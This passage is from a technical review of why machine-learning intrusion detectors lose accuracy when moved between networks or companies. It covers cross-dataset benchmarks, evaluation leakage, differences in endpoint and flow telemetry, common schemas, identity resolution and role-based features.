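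Based on the published precision and recall, the transferred random forest was more likely to raise an alert on a benign flow than on an attack in both tests. It flagged 38% of attacks and about 62% of benign flows on ToN-IoT, and 53% of attacks and about 84% of benign flows on UNSW-NB15.

One model, logistic regression trained on UNSW-NB15, scored well on ToN-IoT, with an accuracy of 77.79% and an F1 of 0.875. But about 78% of the flows in that test were attacks, and the figures imply that the model flagged practically every flow.

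The drop is hard to interpret because the models used all the available features within each dataset, but across datasets they used only the seven that both have, such as duration, protocol and byte counts. Hossain and colleagues did not report within-dataset scores for those seven features, so their results don't separate the effect of losing features from the effect of changing networks. They also replaced categories such as the protocol with numbers, but don't say whether they used the same numbering in both datasets. If they numbered each dataset separately, TCP could have been 1 in one and 3 in the other, which would be a failure of representation in Rahman's terms.

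Hakim and colleagues trained four small models meant for industrial equipment, a decision tree and three neural networks, on the Edge-IIoTset dataset. Each had an F1 of about 0.97 on that dataset. F1 fell to between 0.18 and 0.28 on Gotham, which has traffic from 104 devices, and to between 0.09 and 0.13 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which comes from an industrial control test bed.

Attacks make up 10.6% of Gotham's flows and 7.3% of WUSTL's, so a detector that flagged every flow would have an F1 score of 0.19 on Gotham and 0.14 on WUSTL. On WUSTL, all four models flagged at least 98% of benign flows. On Gotham, the decision tree flagged about 57% of both attacks and benign flows, while the best neural network flagged 61% of attacks and 34% of benign flows. A little of what the neural network had learned did transfer, but its false-positive rate would make it useless to a security operations center.

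The WUSTL records contain no TCP flags, which show whether a connection is opening or closing, so Hakim and colleagues filled those fields with zeros. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the zeros from that of other differences between the networks. A drop in accuracy that seems to come from changing networks can therefore come partly from the tool that exports the flows.

They also scored the models on samples they call balanced, and report that balancing reverses which network looks harder. F1 on WUSTL rose to between 0.39 and 0.53, above every score on Gotham. Judging from the published figures, attacks made up about 37% of the "balanced" WUSTL sample but only 10% of the Gotham one, almost the same as Gotham's natural share. Recall barely changed on either network, so the reversal comes from the extra attacks in the WUSTL sample.

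### What the drop measures

A drop from 0.99 to 0.4 may exaggerate how much performance a detector loses between networks, because the 0.99 may be too high. Most studies get the first score by shuffling all the flows in a dataset and setting some aside for testing. One attack can produce thousands of nearly identical flows, and shuffling puts some of them in the training data and others in the test data. The detector then only has to recognise an attack it has already seen.

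Campos measured how much this matters by holding out whole attacks, or whole days where the data did not identify the attacks. On CIC-IDS2017, a random forest had an F1 of 0.997 when the data was shuffled before being split into training and test sets. With whole attacks held out, the best random forest had an F1 of 0.519, even though the training and test data came from the same network. The table compares the best held-out results on each dataset with the results after transfer.

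| Test data | Model | Trained on the same dataset, whole attacks held out | Trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Random forest | 0.519 | 0.459 |
| 2017 | XGBoost | 0.596 | 0.274 |
| 2018 | Random forest | 0.767 | 0.776 |
| 2018 | XGBoost | 0.580 | 0.381 |

Measured this way, the random forest lost 0.06 in one direction and nothing in the other, while XGBoost lost 0.32 and 0.20. These are probably the best available estimates of the loss from changing networks, but they are rough. Some held-out attacks used tools that did not appear in the training data, so the first column may be too pessimistic. The attacks and features also differ between the two columns. Still, the random forest already had most of the loss that other studies would have attributed to transfer before it was moved to another network.

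Two datasets usually come from different years, but new attacks in the later one may matter more than the passage of time itself. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) tests the two effects separately within CIC-IDS2018. With shuffled data, a random forest had an F1 of about 0.81, averaged equally over 15 classes. Training on the earliest 60% of each class and testing on the latest 40% gave about the same result. Splitting the whole dataset at one point in time, so that seven types of attack appeared only in the test data, reduced F1 to 0.02.

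The last figure exaggerates the failure, because a classifier cannot identify an attack type that was absent from its training data. The middle figure is weak evidence about slow change, because the dataset covers only ten days and most of its attack types ran on just one or two of them. Still, the experiment shows that missing attack types can make performance collapse within a single network, and most pairs of datasets have different attack types.

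The same paper also reports a test of a random forest trained on the benign and distributed DoS flows of CIC-IDS2018 and applied to CIC-DDoS2019. On both days of recording, the detector called almost everything benign and did slightly worse than chance. Of the 45 features the datasets share, 36 had very different distributions. On one day the detector still ranked attacks above benign flows fairly well, so its main fault there was a badly placed threshold. On the other day its ranking was close to chance. The paper notes that the attacks changed along with the network, and does not claim to separate the two effects.

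The CIC datasets have well-known faults. CICFlowMeter split some connections into flows in the wrong places, and some flows are mislabelled. Campos also had to deal with a duplicated column, malformed text and inconsistent labels in the 2017 data. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* reports that the 2018 data has header rows repeated among the records, and dates that software misreads by default, making ten days of recording look like two.

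Liu and colleagues rebuilt both CIC datasets in 2022 with better flow extraction and corrected labels. With whole attacks held out, Campos's best F1 on the 2017 data rose from 0.596 to 0.949 in the corrected version. Campos also removed failed attacks from that version, so the corrections may not explain the whole gain. Even so, bad data clearly lowers scores at a single site, and it would also lower the score of any detector trained elsewhere and tested on the same data.

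Campos did not test transfer between the corrected datasets because the corrected 2018 data, with about 63 million flows, was too large for the available computers. Cantone and colleagues did use corrected data and still found that transferred detectors performed close to chance, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the whole loss. Better labels can even make the measured drop larger if they raise the within-dataset score without changing the transferred score.

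If every attack in a test bed comes from one machine, a model can detect them all by learning that machine's address. Researchers now usually remove addresses, as Campos did, but other fields can provide similar shortcuts. Hakim and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Engelen and colleagues in which classifiers achieved high accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 using only the destination port, the number that identifies the service a connection is for.

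Hakim and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing port numbers with four broad categories: none, well-known, registered and dynamic. The models came to rely on the categories instead. The decision tree's most influential feature was the absence of a destination port, which occurs in 40.5% of attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL. The paper does not show whether the categories helped, because it gives no transfer scores for models that used the raw port numbers.

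Removing suspicious fields may not be enough, because attack tools also leave patterns in timing and size. On CIC-IDS2018, Campos's models were surprisingly good at finding cross-site scripting, an attack that hides malicious code in the text sent to a website, even though flow records contain none of that text. Campos suspects that the models recognised how the test bed's operators ran the attack and would miss the same attack run with another tool.

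### From test beds to enterprises

These results are limited evidence of how a detector trained elsewhere would perform at a company that buys it, because the test beds leave out much of what differs between companies. Flow records contain no user names, so they cannot show what happens when two companies identify accounts differently. A test bed also has no help desk, finance department or administrators with years of accumulated habits, so moving a detector between test beds does little to measure the effect of a different mix of job roles.

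Attacks are also far too common in the test datasets. They make up between 4% and 99.6% of the flows in the datasets that Layeghy and Portmann used, so F1 scores on these datasets don't reflect most of the base-rate problem that Axelsson described.

The evidence is also narrower than it looks from the number of studies, because Campos, Verkerken and colleagues, and *Evaluating the Generalization of Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (2025) all used CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018. Their results repeatedly measure the loss between one pair of test beds, so they can't show how much it would vary across many pairs of companies.

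These tests could overstate or understate how much accuracy a detector loses between companies. Shortcuts and shuffled data inflate the within-dataset score, which makes the drop look larger than a company would see. But real companies differ in more ways than two test beds from the same laboratory do, so the real drop could also be larger than the tests show.

Recorded traffic from real networks would help these tests. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a survey that finds methodological flaws in most widely used benchmarks, describes a newer one, MAWIFlow. It draws on MAWILab, a labelled archive of traffic recorded on an internet backbone link. Its samples date from 2011 to 2021, which makes it useful for studying change over time, but a backbone link carries traffic between networks and shows little of what happens inside a company.

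Apruzzese and colleagues propose a more direct check. A network's owner would infect some of its machines with a botnet such as Rbot, then see whether a detector trained on Rbot flows from another network finds the infected machines. The researchers could not do this themselves because it requires full control of the network and Rbot's command-and-control servers are no longer running.

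## Differences in what security products record

Moving a detector between two test beds changes the traffic, the attacks and often the recording tools at once. The effect of the tools is easier to isolate than that of the traffic or the attacks, because two products can record the same activity differently. Several published lists describe what each product records, and a few experiments vary the records while keeping the attack the same.

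### What endpoint products collect

The best-known comparison is the EDR Telemetry Project, founded by Kostas Tsialemis and hosted on GitHub since 2023. It covers log data that an agent generates automatically and sends in near real time. Its table groups events into categories such as process, file, network and Windows registry activity, and gives each product a status for each event.

A script converts those statuses to points, weights the points by importance and adds them up to get a score. According to a late-2024 copy of the project's description in Ecosyste.ms' *EDR Telemetry*, "yes" earns 1 point, "partially" 0.5 and "no" 0. An event that the agent collects only from Windows's own logs, where the customer must first enable it, also earns 0.5.

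A product earns a full point for an event that it can record but doesn't record by default. This is reasonable for comparing products, but it hides differences between companies that matter for transferring a detector. Two companies can run the same product and have different records because only one of them changed a setting.

Vendors' documentation shows that much of what a security product records depends on settings and add-ons. The table compares Trend Micro's list of the Windows events its agent collects with the Cortex XDR list in Palo Alto Networks' *Endpoint data collection*. It assumes the Cortex customer has turned on continuous data collection.

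| Event on Windows | Trend Micro | Cortex XDR |
|---|---|---|
| Process starts | Standard settings | Yes |
| Process ends | Only in "hypersensitive mode" | Yes |
| File deleted | Only in "hypersensitive mode" | Yes, subject to limits and filters |
| Scheduled task created (event 4698) | Only in "hypersensitive mode" | Only with a data add-on |
| Local account created (event 4720) | Only in "hypersensitive mode" | Only with a data add-on |

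Suppose a detector estimates how many processes are running on a machine by subtracting recorded ends from recorded starts. If the machine starts 2,000 processes a day and nearly all of them finish, the estimate stays roughly level under Cortex. Under Trend Micro's standard settings, it rises by 2,000 a day and soon exceeds any threshold that made sense at the first company.

One product's records can also differ between operating systems. Trend Micro's Linux agent logs the end of a process by default but doesn't log file deletions unless the customer contacts support, so a detector moved from Windows to Linux machines receives different records.

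These lists are an imperfect guide to what an agent records. In Nixu's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, incident responders describe a machine where another security tool had recorded the creation of .tmp files in the Windows temp folder. Defender showed none of these events, although it generally records file creation. An engineer who checked only that both products log file creation would have expected the same events from each.

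What a product records also changes over time. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that Defender would stop generating one type of event about SMB, the Windows file-sharing protocol that intruders often use to move between machines. Microsoft later postponed the change to July 13. Rules that search for those events return nothing after the change, and Microsoft recommended searching for traffic on port 445 instead. If a model used counts of the old event, those counts would fall to zero. A count of port 445 traffic would probably need a new baseline, because it includes every recorded network event on that port.

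### Collected but not always usable

Magonia's *Why the EDR Telemetry Project is Misleading*, a blog post from September 2025, objects that the project gives a product full credit for collecting an event even if customers can't write detection rules that use it. Its main example is CrowdStrike, which ranked first but, according to the post, allows custom rules on only four types of event. The project listed the loading of a DLL (a file of shared program code, which attackers can replace with their own) as fully implemented, but customers could not write a rule for it. CrowdStrike charges extra to export the raw events through its Falcon Data Replicator service.

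According to Magonia's *EDR Telemetry Project Criticism Author Response*, Tsialemis replied that the project had only ever been about telemetry and accused Magonia of spreading misinformation. Magonia pointed out that his launch announcement had said the data would help people "build custom detection rules". A March 2026 follow-up, Magonia's *EDR Telemetry Project*, reported that the project's website invited visitors to "validate detection logic", while the disclaimers about detection were still only on GitHub.

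The project's GitHub page states that the table does not represent a product's ability to detect or prevent a threat. Tsialemis makes the same distinction in an interview with Anvilogic, *What Your EDR Doesn’t See...Kostas Drops Receipts from the Telemetry Trenches*, and recommends that buyers run simulated attacks and check that the expected records appear. Even so, Magonia quotes several Reddit users who cite the scores as proof that one product is better than another.

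Magonia's distinction between collected and usable events matters more for transfer than who ranks first. A vendor's own detector can read events inside the product, while a model the customer runs in a SIEM gets only the events the product exports. Two companies with the same product can therefore give the same model different inputs if only one pays for the export. Neither side in the dispute measured how much any detector's accuracy depends on the missing events.

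How long a product keeps its records can also matter. Tsialemis puts the usual default at 7 to 14 days. A model like Sentinel's trains on the previous 21 days of logs, so a company with that default would first have to export its records to somewhere that keeps them longer.

### Dropped and summarised events

An agent may also discard some of the events it observes. Microsoft Defender has historically left out redundant and irrelevant signals to reduce noise and protect performance, according to *Get greater visibility with aggregated reporting of endpoint telemetry signals* (SaarCohen, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Defender blog. Some customers wanted to see everything, and in January 2025 Microsoft began offering aggregated reporting, an option that adds summaries to the existing records.

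Microsoft's documentation lists hourly summaries for files created, renamed or modified, processes created, and successful or failed connections and logins. A summary of failed logins, for example, gives the account, logon type and number of occurrences.

This can greatly change a count. Suppose an intruder tries 500 wrong passwords on one account in an hour, while an ordinary user mistypes a password three times. The table shows how many "failed logins in the past hour" a program would count under different settings. The limit of ten records an hour is invented for illustration.

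| What the agent sends | What the program counts | Account under attack | Ordinary account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure | Rows | 500 | 3 |
| At most ten failures | Rows | 10 | 3 |
| At most ten failures and an hourly summary | Rows | 11 | 4 |
| At most ten failures and an hourly summary | The number inside the summary | 500 | 3 |

A detector trained where the agent sends every failure might have a threshold of 100, and it would miss the attack in both middle rows. Turning on the summaries barely helps unless someone rewrites the program to read the number they contain. Adding that number to the row count would count some failures twice. Microsoft tells customers to review their existing rules when they turn the option on.

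The summaries don't restore all the lost information. Microsoft lists the properties of a login summary as the account's name, SID and domain, and the logon type. The list doesn't include the address of the machine the login came from, so a detector that builds a graph of which machines connect to which could not add an edge from such a row. The summaries also don't record when events occurred within the hour, so 500 failures in one minute look the same as 500 spread over the whole hour.

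### Timeouts and sampling in flow records

Flow records have a similar problem because the program that writes them, the flow exporter, uses timeouts to separate one record from the next. An idle timeout closes a record after a period without packets. An active timeout closes it after a maximum duration even if packets are still arriving, and the exporter then starts another. The *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) gives 5 to 30 minutes as typical active timeouts.

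Apruzzese and colleagues illustrate the effect with two organisations, each of which sends the same 100-megabyte file between two of its own machines. The transfer takes 8 seconds on a link of 100 megabits per second and 800 seconds on a link of 1 megabit per second. Even with identical settings, the two flow records have very different durations and rates.

Suppose both links are slow but the timeouts differ. With an active timeout of 30 minutes, the first organisation's exporter writes one record of 100 megabytes. With a timeout of 5 minutes, the second organisation's exporter writes three records of about 37.5, 37.5 and 25 megabytes. A detector that has learned that outbound flows above 50 megabytes suggest data theft would flag the transfer at the first organisation and miss it at the second.

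Some networks record only a sample of their flows to save processing and storage. Suppose the exporter keeps each flow with probability p, independently of the others. A machine contacted k times then appears in the log with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. An intruder connects once to each of 40 machines, while an ordinary workstation connects 20 times to each of 3 servers. The detector counts how many different machines the intruder and the workstation each contact.

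| Share of flows kept | Intruder's average count | Workstation's average count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 3 | 37 |
| 50% | 20 | 3.0 | 17 |
| 10% | 4 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

The last column is a small example of Rahman's Δ(f), the gap between attacks and benign activity. The gap almost disappears at 10% sampling because sampling removes most of the intruder's single connections but hardly affects the workstation's repeated ones. Dropping repeated events preserves the number of different machines but lowers the count of attempts, which hides password guessing. A feature may therefore work with one company's method of saving space but fail with another's.

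### What a common schema can fix

Engineers often convert logs from different products into a common schema before analysing them. Two widely used schemas are the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which Amazon Web Services, Splunk and other companies launched in 2022, and the Elastic Common Schema (ECS), from the company behind the Elasticsearch search engine. In ECS, the account in a login is `user.name` and its source address is `source.ip`, whichever product supplied the record. OCSF defines classes of event, such as authentication, each with standard fields and numeric codes. Either schema would remove most of the naming differences between Defender and Carbon Black, and is the natural fix for the renamed fields that Rahman tests.

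The schemas standardise different things. OCSF has a standard code for the Windows logon type, but ECS has no core field for it, and Elastic's Windows collector stores it in a collector-specific field. A detector that reads only the core ECS fields therefore cannot distinguish a Remote Desktop login from a background service starting up.

Two products can also use the same code for different things. ManageEngine's *Telemetry schema*, which uses names similar to OCSF's, codes the account behind a process as 1 for a user, 2 for an administrator and 3 for the system. One product might apply code 2 to anyone with administrator rights on their own laptop, and another only to people who run the whole network. Both would satisfy the schema, but a detector that relied on the code would treat both groups alike.

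A schema also can't supply events that nobody collected. Elastic's *CrowdStrike Integration* imports alerts and telemetry from CrowdStrike's Falcon product, including the raw events from Falcon Data Replicator. A company that doesn't pay for the replicator gets the same field names but fewer events.

Record counts can differ between companies for the same activity, even when every record follows the OCSF schema. OCSF has an optional `count` field for a record that represents a group of events, so one company could send 500 records for 500 failed logins while another sends a single record with a count of 500. A program that counts records would get 500 from the first company and 1 from the second.

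### The same packets through another exporter

A detector can receive different inputs from the same activity, as the inventories and examples above show. This may not reduce its accuracy, since the detector may not depend on the records that changed. To find out, researchers have to vary the records and measure the effect on accuracy.

Pinto, Vitorino and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems*, generated new flows from the original packets of UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017 using HERA, a tool built on the flow exporter Argus. They labelled the new flows using the published attack times and addresses. They then trained four kinds of tree-based model to identify the type of attack, once on the original flows and once on the new ones, keeping 12 matching features for UNSW-NB15 and 10 for CIC-IDS2017.

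Models trained on the HERA versions consistently did better. The packets were the same, so the gain must come from how the tools built, measured and labelled the flows, though it is hard to say how much each contributed. On CIC-IDS2017, HERA may have helped partly by avoiding the known faults in CICFlowMeter's flows and in the original labels. The gain on UNSW-NB15 is harder to attribute to a change of exporter, because many of that dataset's original features already came from Argus.

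Feature matching is also approximate. For CIC-IDS2017, Pinto and colleagues paired CICFlowMeter's average active time, which measures how long a connection stays busy before going quiet, with Argus's average record duration. Record duration depends on how often the exporter starts a new record. By default, HERA writes one every 60 seconds while a connection stays active, and users can reduce this to 1 second. The 800-second file transfer would become 14 records at the default setting and 800 at the 1-second setting.

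Pinto and colleagues review earlier work with similar results. In 2022, Sarhan and colleagues found that models did consistently better on the 43-feature Queensland versions of four datasets than on the originals.

These studies measure how well a model can learn from each version of the records. They don't measure transfer, because each model was trained and tested on records from the same exporter. A transfer test would train a model on the original flows and score it on HERA flows from packets it had not seen. The drop in performance could be much larger than the difference between two separately trained models, because the thresholds in the model's trees would still be fitted to the original exporter's values. The test would need only the packet captures and tools that Pinto and colleagues already used, and a careful match between the two sets of fields.

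### The same attack through different products

AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* also keeps the attack fixed across endpoint products. The simulated intrusion has 14 stages, from the first compromise to control of the company's Windows domain. The testers set every product to detect without blocking, so that none could end the attack early. For each stage, they recorded whether the product raised an alert or only kept records that an analyst could search. They also ran harmless administrative work to check for excessive alerts.

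Nine products earned certification for showing most of the stages with enough context and a manageable number of alerts. AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Bitdefender 2026* (2026) and *EDR Detection ManageEngine 2026* (2026) both report coverage of "a substantial portion of the steps", based on alerts, relevant telemetry or both. A product can therefore get credit for recording a stage without raising an alert.

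The AV-Comparatives test is a better guide than an inventory to what a product shows during an attack, but products differ in their detection logic as well as in what they record. If one product raises an alert and another doesn't, either difference could be the cause. AV-Comparatives also publishes results only for products that passed, which leaves out those with the largest gaps.

### The same attack with fewer records

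*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the records from the effect of the software that reads them. Wang and colleagues used published reports to reconstruct 56 advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are long, targeted intrusions, usually by a skilled group. They generated 16.4 million log records, including normal background activity. Fewer than 0.07% of the records belong to an attack. They then hid different parts of the logs without changing the attacks.

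For each attacker action, they defined which combinations of records would be enough to establish it. For instance, a file-creation record may identify the program responsible only by a process number, so an investigator also needs the record that links that number to a program. With all logs available, 70.1% of the actions that the logs could establish needed at least two records. Losing one type of event can therefore make another type much less useful.

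The main experiments used ten of the intrusions. The table shows how many of the attacker's actions the remaining records could still establish.

| Records available | Actions with enough evidence |
|---|---|
| All | 97.3% |
| All endpoint records, about half of network records | 94.7% |
| Endpoint records only | 85.3% |
| Only the most recent 4 to 8 hours, depending on the source | 65.3% |
| Network records only | 37.3% |

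The percentages for all records, endpoint records and network records correspond to 73, 64 and 28 of 75 actions. Wang and colleagues report that either kind of record alone was enough for 19 actions (25.3%), so 45 actions needed endpoint records and 9 needed network records. These three groups add up to 73, so no action required both kinds. A company with only network monitoring would miss most of the evidence because programs that start processes or write files on a single machine may send nothing over the network.

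The 4-to-8-hour limits are far shorter than a real company's retention period, but half of the ten reconstructed attacks lasted less than about five hours. The 65.3% figure illustrates what happens when an intrusion begins before the oldest surviving log, and isn't an estimate for any particular retention policy.

Wang and colleagues then had eleven large language models investigate the logs. Each model received three unverified leads, only one of which came from the intrusion. It could search the logs before writing a report that cited individual records. An action counted as covered if the report cited enough records to establish it.

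For actions that both the full logs and the endpoint records could establish, the investigators' coverage fell only slightly when they had endpoint records alone, from 27.5% to 25.9%. But they no longer cited enough evidence for 35.5% of the actions they had covered with full logs, even though that evidence was still available. This works out to a loss of about 9.8% of all the actions compared, mostly offset by new coverage of about 8.2%.

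In 72.7% of the losses, the investigator's searches never returned all the records it needed. In the rest, the searches returned these records but the report did not cite them. With full logs, one agent found the endpoint records showing that a web server process had created a malicious file. With only endpoint logs, it searched for a web-access log that was no longer available and never found those records, although they had not changed.

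The effect also varied by model. Among actions with the same supporting records in both conditions, MiniMax-M3 found enough evidence for 62.5% with full logs and 40.6% with endpoint logs. All five GPT models did better with endpoint logs, perhaps because they had fewer irrelevant records to search.

The 35.5% figure probably overstates the effect of the missing logs. The comparison uses separate runs, and a language model that investigates the same records twice may follow different leads. Some previously covered actions would therefore have been missed even if the telemetry had not changed. All the logs are also synthetic, and ten intrusions are a small sample.

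The figure doesn't measure a loss of detector accuracy, because these investigators can notice that a log is missing and search elsewhere, while a trained detector computes the same features whatever is available. The table of available evidence is more relevant to detectors, but it isn't a strict limit on them either. A detector may raise a useful alert from one suspicious record, even if that record isn't enough to establish what happened.

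Gains could easily hide losses in the same way with detectors. Suppose a team replays the same 50 attacks at two sites and a detector flags 20 at each. The true-positive rate is 40% at both, but at the second site the detector might have missed seven of the attacks it caught at the first and caught seven others. Comparing the results attack by attack would reveal this and show the team which attacks' records to check first.

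## Experiments on identity, roles and network layout

Even when two companies record the same events, a detector still has to match each record to a person or machine. Companies name accounts differently, employ different proportions of administrators and route connections along different paths. Any of these differences can change a detector's inputs without any change in how attackers behave.

### One person, several nodes

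Suppose an accountant named Maria Lopez logs in to a finance server, reads her email and opens a shared folder, all in one day. Different logs might identify her in these ways:

| Identifier | Value |
|---|---|
| Account name | `mlopez` |
| Email-style name | `maria.lopez@contoso.com` |
| Security identifier | `S-1-5-21-…-1104` |
| Laptop's network address | `10.0.4.17` in the morning, `10.0.4.52` in the afternoon |

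A program that draws a graph with one node for each distinct value would give five nodes to a user recorded under five different values. If an intruder stole that user's password and visited a dozen machines, each node might show only a few of the visits.

Splitting one person's activity between two identities also creates false alarms, because many graph detectors treat new connections as suspicious. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who each use five servers, and it switches from a product that logs account names to one that logs email-style names. The next morning the graph contains 5,000 new connections, all of them routine.

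Addresses can cause the opposite error. Networks commonly assign addresses to laptops for a limited time, so by the afternoon `10.0.4.17` might belong to the laptop of a colleague in sales. A graph that identifies machines by address gives that laptop the history of Maria's, so a login from it to the finance server looks normal.

Rahman proposes to deal with both errors before the data reaches any detector. A function gives every record an identifier by matching cleaned-up names, estimating the probability that two records match, or grouping records in a graph. The formal condition is that two records get the same identifier only if they refer to the same thing. This rules out merging Maria with her colleague, but it also allows a function that gives every record its own identifier. Rahman's text also requires the converse, that records of the same thing get the same identifier. This is often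 harder to achieve because nothing in a login record proves that `mlopez` and `maria.lopez@contoso.com` are one person, though an accurate staff directory could.

### One account, several people

A service account belongs to a program or a shared task rather than to one employee. In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) found many of them in 15 months of Dropbox logins by 634 accounts on 2,327 machines. For example, engineers building a new version of Dropbox's desktop program ran a script that sent commands to test machines under a service account. In a graph with one node per account, all these engineers appear as a single node that logs in from many places, so an intruder using the account from one more laptop would hardly change the graph.

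Hopper, a lateral movement detector built by Ho and colleagues, tries to identify the person who started a chain of logins, even if later logins use other accounts. If the chain starts at a laptop, Hopper treats the laptop's owner as that person. For each login from a server, it looks for logins that arrived at that server during the previous 24 hours. If none of them used the same account as the new login, somebody has switched credentials. Hopper then raises an alert if the chain reaches a machine that the person who started it has not used in the past 30 days.

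Often several people, including the account's owner, have recently logged in to the server. The logs don't show which of them used the account, so Hopper scores these uncertain chains by how rare their connections are and alerts on the most unusual ones, up to a daily limit.

Hopper detected 309 of 327 attacks, or 94.5%, with about nine false alerts a day. A professional team staged one of the attacks, and the researchers simulated the rest. Hopper missed nine of the other 18 attacks because the identity data listed the wrong owner for a machine or confused a laptop with a server. With the correct entries, Hopper could detect all nine, which would raise the detection rate to 97.2% without any change to the model.

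Uncertainty about who had acted also caused roughly three in ten of the false alerts, judging from the published percentages. In many of these cases, several administrators had recently logged in to the same gateway machine, and one of them had gone on to a rarely used server.

Service accounts produced about 42,000 single-login chains that Hopper would otherwise have treated as switched credentials. To avoid these alerts, Hopper listed account names that matched no employee and appeared on more than ten source machines. Dropbox's security team reviewed the list, and Hopper then ignored logins by those accounts. Many of these accounts at Dropbox could run only a limited set of commands. If another company gave its service accounts wide permissions, the same filter could hide an intruder who had stolen a service account.

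### Changing only the identifiers

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, a study of detectors that read provenance graphs. They staged an attack on a Windows test machine, kept the logs the same, and changed only the rule for turning log entries into nodes.

Their standard rule identifies a process by its program's file path and its process number, which the operating system assigns when the program starts. It identifies a network node by domain name, by web address if there is no domain, or otherwise by the source and destination addresses and ports. They tried five alternatives:

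| Alternative | Process nodes | Network nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard rule | Addresses and ports, without domains or web addresses |
| 2 | Standard rule | Source and destination addresses |
| 3 | File path only | Standard rule |
| 4 | Standard rule | Destination address only |
| 5 | File path only | Destination address only |

The AUROC of the detector Magic ranged from 52.93%, barely better than guessing, to 81.06%, depending on the rule. Two other detectors, Nodlink and Orthrus, varied by less than 10%.

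Magic learns from the types of a node's neighbours and of the links between them, and doesn't use names. This probably makes it more sensitive to the rule for identifying network nodes. Suppose a browser connects to the same server 100 times, from a different port each time. If the identifier includes ports, the browser has 100 neighbours, but if it includes only the destination address, the browser has one. Nodlink relies heavily on the text of command lines and file names, which stays the same under every rule. The rule also changes the size of the graph, which had 4,463 nodes when the identifier was only the destination address and 24,623 when it included ports.

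The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment used a single attack, which accounts for 44 nodes under the standard rule, compared with about 23,600 benign ones. Each rule also produces a different set of nodes to rank, so some of the change in AUROC may come from that difference rather than from what Magic learned. Xiao and colleagues do not report training with one rule and testing with another, as would happen if a detector moved between companies that built their graphs differently. The loss could well be larger in that case.

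The choice of identifier also affects how good a detector appears to be. When one program runs many times, each run can become a separate node. Xiao and colleagues counted the nodes that detectors flagged in a real attack that used servers to mine cryptocurrency, and then counted the distinct programs, files and addresses behind them, which they call entities. Precision follows from their counts:

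| Detector | Malicious nodes flagged | Benign nodes flagged | Precision by node | Malicious entities flagged | Benign entities flagged | Precision by entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodlink | 27,329 | 39,817 | 41% | 112 | 321 | 26% |
| Magic | 14,808 | 112,846 | 12% | 125 | 9,854 | 1.3% |

Magic's precision differs by a factor of nine depending on whether results are counted by node or by program, for the same alerts on the same machine. A vendor that counts by node and a customer that counts by program could therefore disagree about whether a detector has become worse, even if it hasn't changed.

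### When busy accounts are normal

Better identifiers don't help if the people behind them do different jobs. Suppose a detector counts how many machines, or hosts, each account reaches in a time window. Office staff reach 1, administrators reach 20, and an intruder reaches 8. If a share *a* of benign accounts belongs to administrators, the benign mean is

(1 − *a*) × 1 + *a* × 20 = 1 + 19*a*

The table shows the effect of increasing *a*. Δ is the intruder's count minus the benign mean, and Rahman defines a feature's orientation by the sign of Δ.

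| | 5% administrators | 50% administrators | 60% administrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign mean | 1.95 | 10.5 | 12.4 |
| Intruder's count | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Δ | +6.05 | −2.5 | −4.4 |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| False-positive rate if the threshold is 5 hosts | 5% | 50% | 60% |

No account's behavior changes across the three columns, but the feature changes sign when administrators make up 7/19, or about 37%, of benign accounts. AUROC falls below 0.5 only when they pass 50%, because it depends on how many benign accounts rank above the intruder, not how far above. A negative Δ is therefore a warning that the ranking may have reversed, but does not prove it.

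Few companies employ as many administrators as office workers, but the benign accounts in a particular window could have such a mix, for example at night, when most activity is maintenance. The example is also simpler than real data. A decision tree could work perfectly in all three columns by flagging only counts between 5 and 15, but real counts overlap. A model can also learn "more hosts means more suspicious" at the first company without learning an upper limit, because the data there doesn't require one.

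Comparing each account with others in the same role restores the signal if the intruder is using an office worker's account. The comparison is then 8 against 1, so Δ is +7 and AUROC is 1 whatever the mix. If the intruder has stolen an administrator's account, the comparison is 8 against 20, and the account looks quieter than other administrators' accounts at every company. The detector would need another feature to find it, such as whether the account reaches hosts that administrators don't normally use.

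The comparison also depends on knowing the roles accurately. Suppose each company's staff directory lists one administrator in ten as office staff. At the company with 5% administrators, about 0.5% of the accounts labelled as office staff would exceed the threshold of 5 hosts. At the company with 50%, about 9% would. Errors in the directory would therefore bring back part of the original problem.

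### Learning roles from behaviour

A detector can infer roles from the logs instead of depending on a directory. Powell (2021) does this for machines in *Role-based lateral movement detection with unsupervised learning*. A workstation may contact a new file server, but it has usually contacted file servers before. An intruder is more likely to connect it to an unusual type of machine, such as another workstation or an internet-connected device.

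Powell's detector lists the machines that each monitored machine has communicated with over several weeks. It ranks the ports each of those other machines uses by number of connections, and cuts the list at the first port with less than a third as many connections as the port above it. This removes most of the temporary port numbers that machines choose at random when they start a connection. On one domain controller, a server that checks logins for a Windows network, port 636 had 8,289 connections. Port 139 came next with 2,282, below the cutoff of 2,763, so the detector dropped it.

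The detector groups machines with similar port use and treats each group as a role. It raises an alert when a machine contacts a new peer that doesn't fit any of its existing groups. Powell tested it on 125 important machines at a real enterprise and got about 30 alerts a day, or about one per machine every four days. This workload is manageable, but the alert count doesn't show how many intrusions the detector would find.

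The roles have no names and come entirely from local records, so the method would still work if two companies ran the same service on different ports. But servers of the same type within a company have to use the same ports. In Powell's data, two domain controllers behaved differently from the others, and one grouping method put them in groups of their own. The better methods found between 22 and 32 roles per machine on average, and those that found more tended to raise more alerts. A company adopting the method would still have to choose how finely to divide roles.

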